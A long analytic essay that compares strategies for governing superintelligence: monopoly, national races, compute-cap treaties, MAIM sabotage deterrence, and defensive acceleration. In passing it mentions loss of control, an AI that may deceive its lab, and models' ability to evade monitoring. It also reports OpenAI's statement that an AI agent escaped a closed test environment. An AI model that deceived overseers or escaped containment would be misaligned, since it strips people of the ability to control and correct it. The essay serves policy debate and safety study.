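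Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its competitors can overtake it, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton. Surveillance and mind control might prevent any challenge from within, so the singleton could last forever.

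The argument from abundance answers only part of this concern. People would still depend on the rulers' goodwill and could do nothing if it ran out. A bolder version of the argument holds that generous members of the ruling group could protect the public by threatening terrible retaliation if their colleagues tried to cut off the public's share. North Korea's nuclear weapons restrain a much stronger United States in a similar way. But this protection works only if several people can each cause a catastrophe, which is the situation the monopoly was supposed to end. If deterrence can keep the peace within a ruling group, it is less clear why it could not do so among a few states.

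Developers could instead build AI that refuses some orders. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, just as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Such a system would no longer be purely intent-aligned. Someone would also have to choose the principles while outsiders could still influence the choice, and secrecy and haste would make that debate difficult.

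### One Western project or several

A milder form of centralisation would be to merge the West's AGI projects into one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Forethought's 2024 note examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Western companies would stop racing each other. The gain might be modest, because a government could also restrain separate companies by regulation, and because competition leads companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

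The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States could lengthen its lead by pooling its chips, which would give it more time to pause before superintelligence. But China could respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had sold the project to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to slow down when a pause was needed.

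A single project gives thieves fewer places to break into, but it is a more valuable target. Suppose each of three projects has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project is safer unless the extra attention from thieves raises its risk above 27%. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but would provoke more serious and perhaps earlier attacks, and does not know which effect is larger. It suspects that merging projects would do more to protect models from weak thieves than from China.

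It is clearer that centralisation would concentrate power, because one project would have more resources, closer ties to the government and no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would spread some of the benefits. But these arrangements would depend on government policy, and the government could end them more easily than it could recreate an industry of competing developers.

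Forethought concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses how unsure it is. This conclusion depends on the offence-defence balance. As Forethought acknowledges, preventing theft matters more if AI makes possible weapons that strongly favour attack. A reader who accepts the instability argument could weigh the same effects and favour a merger. The 2026 note is more favourable to joint projects because it mostly addresses who should be in charge if the first project is going to rule the world anyway, which is a different question.

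### The harm done by planning a pivotal act

Critch accepts that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that the world must not let unsafe AGI projects run, but he denies that the first group to build AGI has to stop them itself. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that influential outsiders had not believed possible. It can show these capabilities to those outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

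He also expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to attack its competitors has to recruit people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as an enemy. They will cooperate badly with other institutions, and in time with each other. Staff who leave will tell others about the plan. Competitors will then fear for their property and even their lives, and take more risks to reach AGI first. If the laboratory gets there first, it will be under pressure to strike before anyone can stop it, using an AI that may be deceiving it.

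Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, perhaps with electromagnetic pulses that do not need a nuclear explosion. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the people planning to do it.

One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts have considered governments but despaired of persuading them, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The real disagreement is probably about whether governments can be persuaded. Another commenter suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. A project with no allies needs an AI powerful enough to overcome the world, while one with broad support can manage with a weaker system, which is also easier to align and test. This favours Critch's approach even for someone who doubts that governments will act in time, because any support the project gains reduces how powerful its AI has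 to be.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for a national race by starting from the assumptions that make one look necessary. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They then consider how a rival would respond.

A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent for good has a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories. It would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, and might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. If the leader's security is weak, the rival could keep up by stealing the research instead. Good security would leave it only the option of force, and very tight security might even help the attacker by concentrating the project in a few places.

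Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and there is nobody to beat.
- The leader might hide its progress. But the project's energy use, supply chain and staff would probably give it away.
- The rival might think it could win the race itself. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

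War is the first of three barriers. The second is keeping control of the AI. A state probably needs a sudden advance to gain a decisive advantage, because a gradual one would let others catch up or intervene. But a sudden advance leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third barrier is the effect on the winner's own politics. If a state had a 70% chance of getting past each barrier, independent of the others, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 34%.

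A state might still race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will take the 10% risk. Cooperation can change this calculation, because an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

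Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma. They give each state a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 instead of 2), and by racing if it expects its rival to race (1 instead of 0). With these scores, holding back has the higher expected score whenever the rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This threshold depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

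The trap is a stronger argument against racing to beat China than against seeking dominance for other reasons. Someone who fears that AGI will eventually reach terrorists and malcontents has a motive to take control even if no other state is racing, so the first of the three escapes remains open. If two governments both held back, that fear would remain unless they also stopped everyone else. But a project with this motive would still have to keep control of its AI and its leaders, and it would frighten its rivals once they noticed it.

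### Preventive war over AI

It is uncertain whether a rival would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a country that races: another country may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. On the second, they note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would become overwhelmingly strong. Governments also cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

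There are several reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks and air strikes might not end a rival's programme. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, citing a working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American policy institute. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might lead a government to take a similar risk. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin.

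The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a rival has much less reason to attack, but the leader is also much less likely to dominate the world. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was vulnerable might still fire first in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give America time to make its AI safe. He seems to assume that China would not attack before America finished, and that Washington would then use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. They also doubt that China is racing, since it does not appear to be doing so, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes. An American sprint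 might therefore create the competitor it was meant to beat. Because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, they would prefer Washington to share its safety research, much as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Comparing a monopoly with many holders

An attempt to establish a benevolent monopoly can end badly through war before it is established, loss of control of the AI, or misuse of the monopoly by its rulers or by someone who seizes it from them. The figures below are invented and assume that the three risks are independent.

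| War on the way | Loss of control | Misuse or seizure | Chance of a bad end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 62% |

If all the disasters are equally bad, someone who accepts the middle row's estimates should prefer a monopoly only if a multipolar world has more than a 35% chance of failing. That chance must include wars and accidents, which may be more likely when more groups are building AGI. The attempt to create a monopoly could also fail without causing a disaster, in which case the world would have run the risk of war and still have many holders. Nobody has reliable figures for these possibilities, so people who agree on the dangers can still disagree completely about the remedy.

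The disasters also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Nobody recovers from extinction, whoever causes it. After a lesser disaster in a multipolar world, the surviving countries can rebuild, and they can still agree to centralise, although this becomes harder as AGI spreads. A monopoly can share out its power later only if its rulers consent. This difference favours waiting to centralise if warning signs are likely to come before the worst attacks, but centralising early if the first successful attack could kill everyone.

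A temporary monopoly, such as Forethought's coalition with a fixed term, aims to provide the protection of a single authority without making it permanent. It is hard to make the project give up its power when the term ends. Its members might manage this if each kept control of something the project needed, such as its chips or data centres. The authority would then last only as long as they agreed to it. A superintelligence able to build its own chips could let whoever commanded it do without the members.

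## The case for limits enforced by treaty or by threat

Supporters of enforced limits want nobody to have dangerous AI, at least for now, whereas a dominant authority would keep it for itself. If nobody builds AGI that can improve its own design, it cannot spread, and whether attack beats defence matters much less. Such limits do not obviously need a single ruler. Governments could agree on them and inspect one another, or each could threaten to wreck any project that goes too far.

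### A treaty that stops the largest training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country. They think an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by just those two countries might gain a couple of years.

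Their main cap is on the computation used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The cap is low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. By the proposal's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have prohibited training either one. People could keep using existing models.

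To check this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first need physical access to it. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, but each country would also gather its own evidence, since neither would trust the other. Penalties would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means, presumably including sabotage, to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offender's work.

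A cap on computation would not remain effective for long by itself, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would then no longer require permission. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

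The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a new algorithm leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does. If the research continued in secret, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

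They accept other drawbacks too. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn industrial secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring. They reply to the worry about abuse that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who prefers a race, but less so to someone who wants wide access and stronger defence. They tell the second person that at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, will almost certainly be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, AI able to attack may arrive before anyone has finished protecting the systems it can attack. The first claim is the premise that some attack will beat every defence, and they offer no more evidence for it than Herd or Tyre did.

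Timing is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. After that point, the coalition would have to control both training and what people do with finished models. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. If they are right, a treaty signed today would need more intrusive inspection than the 2025 draft describes.

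The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a globally monitored project can develop AI cautiously. The instability argument applies even if AI is obedient from the start, so meeting the two alignment conditions would not be enough to answer it. The other two would help, but they amount to further enforced limits and a central project. The treaty would therefore postpone the choice between the remedies. The delay could be very valuable if people used it to build better defences against disease and hacking, although some of those defences might need more capable AI than the treaty allows.

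### A one-month pause and a convention

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like this. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, sketches a smaller commitment that the United States could make now and carry out later. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would declare the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. The United States would then stop developing frontier AI for one month and host a convention to draft treaties. These would cover how far AI may develop, who may have it, new weapons of mass destruction, and claims to resources in space.

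Other countries could send delegates to the convention only if they verifiably paused as well and did not try to steal models. MacAskill does not name a body to inspect compliance, and he expects Washington to make most of the decisions. If America's lead is well over a month, it would lose little by pausing, so the promise is fairly easy to keep. The pause would end after the month unless the parties extended it.

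This plan limits AI only briefly and leaves the delegates to deal with the instability argument, but it does set when they would do so. The declaration must come late enough for politicians to believe in the danger, but while other countries can still threaten to withhold essential equipment, steal models or, in the worst case, use nuclear weapons. Once they lose that leverage, the leading country could ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill suggests that the treaties could build in their own enforcement, for example by requiring that further development go through an international collaboration. But drafting such an arrangement in a month would be remarkable, and he concedes that the plan fails if the explosion takes only days or weeks. A commenter worried instead that everyone would wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually.

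### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 30 November Altman and Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

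Under the proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The company says that it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

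The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so a lower number means a better model. Pachocki would have developers agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can monitor AI better than they do now, for example with a successor to the practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

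Comparing companies fairly takes care, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each give a word a probability of 1/16. A model that splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2 and would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this distortion.

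Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's figures. He said he was eager to work on shared measures, but perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It does not capture the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures he used in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

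Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage alone would push companies to do more in the second, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, he would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the actual dangers, but a developer can influence all of them, so someone independent would have to take them.

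Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first draft, but a limit without an inspector or a penalty binds only the companies that choose to join.

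The proposal is also aimed at a somewhat different danger. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman fear that even perfectly aligned AI could be too far beyond human understanding to control. But a threshold based on whether people can monitor a model would allow one that its owner can monitor and intends to use for a first strike. To answer the instability argument, the safeguards would also have to cover who may use the model and for what.

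### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for limits enforced by threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. Without verification and the threat of force, they think, each side would assume that the other was cheating and carry on. They also reject a national race for a monopoly, because rivals would see the data centres from space and act before the race was lost.

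They propose to rely on that reaction. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it to the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

1. A state makes a bid for dominance, most likely by letting AI do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.
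2. Rival states find out through espionage.
3. They conclude that they are in danger whether the project succeeds or fails, because its owner will either dominate them or lose control of the AI.
4. They sabotage the project before it is finished.
5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

Sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival might first steal information, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. The next stage would be missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

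A state would find it hard to protect its project. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still hack it, recruit its staff or attack it during construction. MAIM therefore depends on offence having the advantage against large AI projects. On this view, the same imbalance that makes a world of many AIs seem unstable would stop anyone from building the most dangerous ones. Better computer security could also weaken the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers once agreed to restrict missile defences.

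Threats do little to deter small hidden groups, so the plan also includes a non-proliferation policy to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track advanced chips, protect the weights of powerful models against theft, and have companies build in safeguards and check who their customers are. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread technology that favours defence widely and withhold only what is both potentially catastrophic and better for attack. They put in the second group technology for engineering diseases and for attacking power and water systems, where operators can leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades.

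### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

A state would lose much less from the sabotage of its AI project than from nuclear retaliation. Let *W* be what it would gain from a successful bid, *C* what it would lose if rivals sabotaged the project, and *s* the chance that they do so successfully. The bid has an expected value of (1 − *s*)*W* − *sC*, so it stops being worthwhile when:

*s* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *C*)

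The table uses invented values and sets the gain from success at 100.

| Loss if rivals sabotage the project | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter a bid |
|---|---|
| 10 (some computers and a year's work) | 91% |
| 100 (severe retaliation as well) | 50% |
| 1,000 (national ruin) | 9% |

If sabotage would only wreck the project, it has to be nearly certain to succeed to deter a government. A government that thinks its own AI might escape control would value winning less and be easier to deter, but one that fears its rivals will win if it holds back would value winning more. Rivals can strengthen deterrence by threatening more than the data centre, but that makes the threat more like an ordinary threat of war.

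The success of sabotage is harder to judge when it is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often go wrong by themselves, because this gives saboteurs cover. But a victim that blames bad luck has not learned that its rivals will stop it, and the saboteur may not know whether the damage will last or the project will start again. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that every state's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, even if individual acts stay hidden. Leaders may still doubt a threat that they have never knowingly seen anyone carry out.

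It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI only assists, but a laboratory could move gradually from assistance to autonomy as people approve more of the AI's work without reading it. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and Kaplan's figures show how a respectable measure can rank two models in the wrong order. A spy agency with less information than the developers would make worse assessments. A project is in danger if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so in practice the most frightened government would set the limit for everyone. Other governments might not know what that limit was.

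Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to get states to accept inspections. A state that lets inspectors in can show that its data centres only run ordinary services, and rivals then have no reason to attack them. AI inspectors might one day examine the code on site and report only whether it complies, without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states should state in advance how they would escalate, to avoid misunderstandings, and build data centres far from cities. States should also develop more ways to sabotage a project by hacking, so that they do not have to use missiles.

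These measures would reduce the danger of escalation but also remove much of the difference between MAIM and a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM can stabilise the situation without long negotiations, but their plan for maintaining it includes inspections, agreed rules about fortification and perhaps a shared off-switch. Scher and colleagues begin with inspections and reserve disruption for states that refuse to comply. The two plans could produce similar arrangements, but the collapse of a treaty would return the parties to racing, whereas a misjudged act of sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers.

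MAIM is also a temporary measure, and a shorter one, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect it to encourage states to verify one another's work, so that those states can later develop more capable AI without provoking an attack. MAIM could delay a superintelligence that belongs to one state, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how several states could live with one another's superintelligence afterwards.

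### Making the future AI punish cheats

Breaking any of these agreements could bring enormous gains, and a successful cheat might become too powerful to punish. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself should punish cheats. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who gains by breaking an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. The declaration would be so widely known that developers could hardly keep it out of a model's training data. A friendly superintelligence would then learn that its makers had cheated and would refuse to reward them or penalise them.

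If the penalty is twice the gain, a cheat who cares only about the expected result should hold back when the chance of punishment is more than 50%. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the threshold falls to 10%. The declaration needs no inspectors and not everyone has to sign it, because even a rogue developer would have to worry about how its own AI would react.

An owner who meant to cheat would not order an intent-aligned AI to punish them for it. Manheim accepts that somebody might build an AI that ignores past promises, but says this would be disastrous for its makers because they could not trust it. That does not follow, because an AI could be loyal to its owner and still ignore promises made to others. Manheim's proposal works best on developers who are unsure whether their AI has values of its own. It works worst in the case Herd fears, where a ruthless owner has an obedient AI.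 Manheim claims only that the proposal would shift incentives at the margin, which seems fair.

If it did work, the enforcer would be the most powerful AI in the world and would judge its own makers. That would seem to make it a dominant authority, even if it only enforced rules that people had written.

### Whether an enforcer is a ruler under another name

The same question arises for a treaty. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would come close to being a dominant authority over AI for everyone outside the United States and China. If a company in a third country wanted to train a large model, it would first be unable to buy the chips, then its government would face sanctions, and finally somebody might sabotage the project. That government might have no vote on the council, although the council could add members. The non-proliferation half of *Superintelligence Strategy* would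 put weaker actors in much the same position.

The two leading powers, by contrast, could not overrule each other. Each would keep to the limits for fear of how the other would respond to a violation, so the treaty would still rest partly on deterrence. Unlike a singleton, which has one agency at the top, this council would have two, and either could make it collapse.

The council would be less dangerous than a monopoly. It would not need a superintelligence, so its members would still depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. It would govern only one technology, and if one country became a tyranny, the other would not automatically become one too. The two governments could still agree to use the monitoring against their own citizens or to keep smaller countries poor, and nobody outside would be strong enough to stop them.

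It would also be more fragile. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to choose between tolerating the risk and abandoning the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves. Their draft leaves existing chips in use, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give the rest of the world a decade or more to respond, but it would also remove the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

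## The case for spreading AI and strengthening defence

Other writers argue that people can change the offence-defence balance. They would let AI spread, put far more work into defence, and make attackers expect punishment. Most of them accept that widespread AI would be dangerous without this work. They doubt that a monopoly or a permanent ban would be safer.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in November 2023. According to the d/acc research group, he was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for faster technological progress in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. As Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc*, the idea is to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, and to prefer those that give no extra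 power to a central authority. His examples include:

- **Biology:** air filters, pocket air testers, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.
- **Computers:** mathematical proofs that software does what it should, secure chips, and "sandboxes" that stop one faulty program from damaging the rest of a machine.
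- **Information:** prediction markets, and Community Notes, a system through which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.
- **Physical security:** solar panels and batteries, which make a place less dependent on a distant power station.

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that such tools stop without any compulsion. The tools' effects multiply together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters in buildings halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people also wear masks or stay at home when their testers detect the virus, and this prevents two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise pass on, the figure falls to 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6). The outbreak then dies out because the figure is below 1, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

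His reason for wanting stronger defence is close to the instability argument. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all followed by rule by the strongest. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but ignore defence, because someone could still cause a catastrophe or set themselves up permanently as everyone's protector.

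He distrusts central control because danger often comes from the centre. He writes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also thinks an AI disaster is most likely to be caused by armies, which safety laws usually exempt. The Covid examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but not that decentralised ones would have made fewer.

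Buterin was most persuaded by the objection that superintelligence might arrive before anyone has built these defences. To prepare for that, he would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a weekly permission. The permission would cover all chips or none, so no country could exempt its own army.

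### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives a reason to expect that the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists will fail. She distinguishes between limiting the most advanced systems, which always need enormous computing clusters, and limiting a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The first systems to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching them falls quickly. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster runs on a powerful laptop.

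Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch only a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

She would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI systems and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Here is an example with invented dates:

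| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Tests show that AI will soon be able to help a novice shut down a hospital's computers |
| July 2027 | One company's private model can do it |
| July 2028 | A model that anyone can download can do it |

The adaptation buffer is 12 months. If hospitals need two years to repair their systems and start when the private model appears, they will finish in July 2029, a year too late. Starting at the first warning would let them finish in January 2029, still six months too late. They would be ready in time if developers also held back downloadable versions for another six months. Toner recommends both better forecasts and short release delays, and opposes only making the delay permanent.

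Hospitals and governments could use the time in many ways that need no AI. Toner suggests training the people who run power and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Defenders could also use the private model to find weaknesses before attackers have one as capable.

The plan depends on the length of the buffer, which might be much shorter than in the example. If a downloadable model appeared three months after the private one, even hospitals that started at the first warning would finish 15 months too late. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if progress is very fast and several threats arrive together. She also says it does not address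 AI that tries to take over on its own.

### Resilience and single points of failure

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses along with bad ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting in advance to make harm from shocks less likely and less severe.

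They also think experts are unlikely to agree on how dangerous AI is, so governments should prefer policies that would help no matter who is right. Examples include better early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

They also think that limiting who has AI makes society brittle. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, one theft or one cheaper training method could remove that protection all at once, and people who had relied on it would have few other defences. With few models on the market, many products would also share the same model, so one flaw would affect them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

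Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological attacks by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, because this works whether the attacker learned the method from an AI, a website or a textbook. The same reasoning applies to other attacks that need physical materials or equipment. Such restrictions would not help in Bostrom's imaginary world of easy nuclear weapons, where the materials are glass, metal and a battery, which are too common to restrict.

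They favour open release of models and wide access to AI for defenders, but concede that both would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They recommend both cautiously for now, and want governments to be better prepared to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept most of their proposals but reject these two, which are the ones that spread AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) estimates that publicly available capabilities trail the best models by a few months at most, and concludes that restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities only briefly. It acknowledges that the change would not be smooth, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. The paper's argument shows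 why resilience would be useful, but by its own account governments have so far invested little in it.

### Using AI to build the defences

AI itself might supply much of the missing effort. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then helps them even more. In the other, people use AI that is still safe to make the world better able to withstand the next generation of AI. He hopes the second loop will stay ahead of the first, or else help people slow it down.

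AI workers could repair software on a scale human programmers never could, watch for AI systems operating without permission, detect attempts to manipulate people, and develop cheap tests and treatments for new diseases. Ordinary AI systems would also compete with a hostile one for the jobs and investments that might make it rich. Carlsmith expects little from this competition, and Otto and SammyDMartin explain why its effect may be weak. Law-abiding AI would compete only for legal work, so a hostile system could still steal or blackmail, and it may not need much money anyway.

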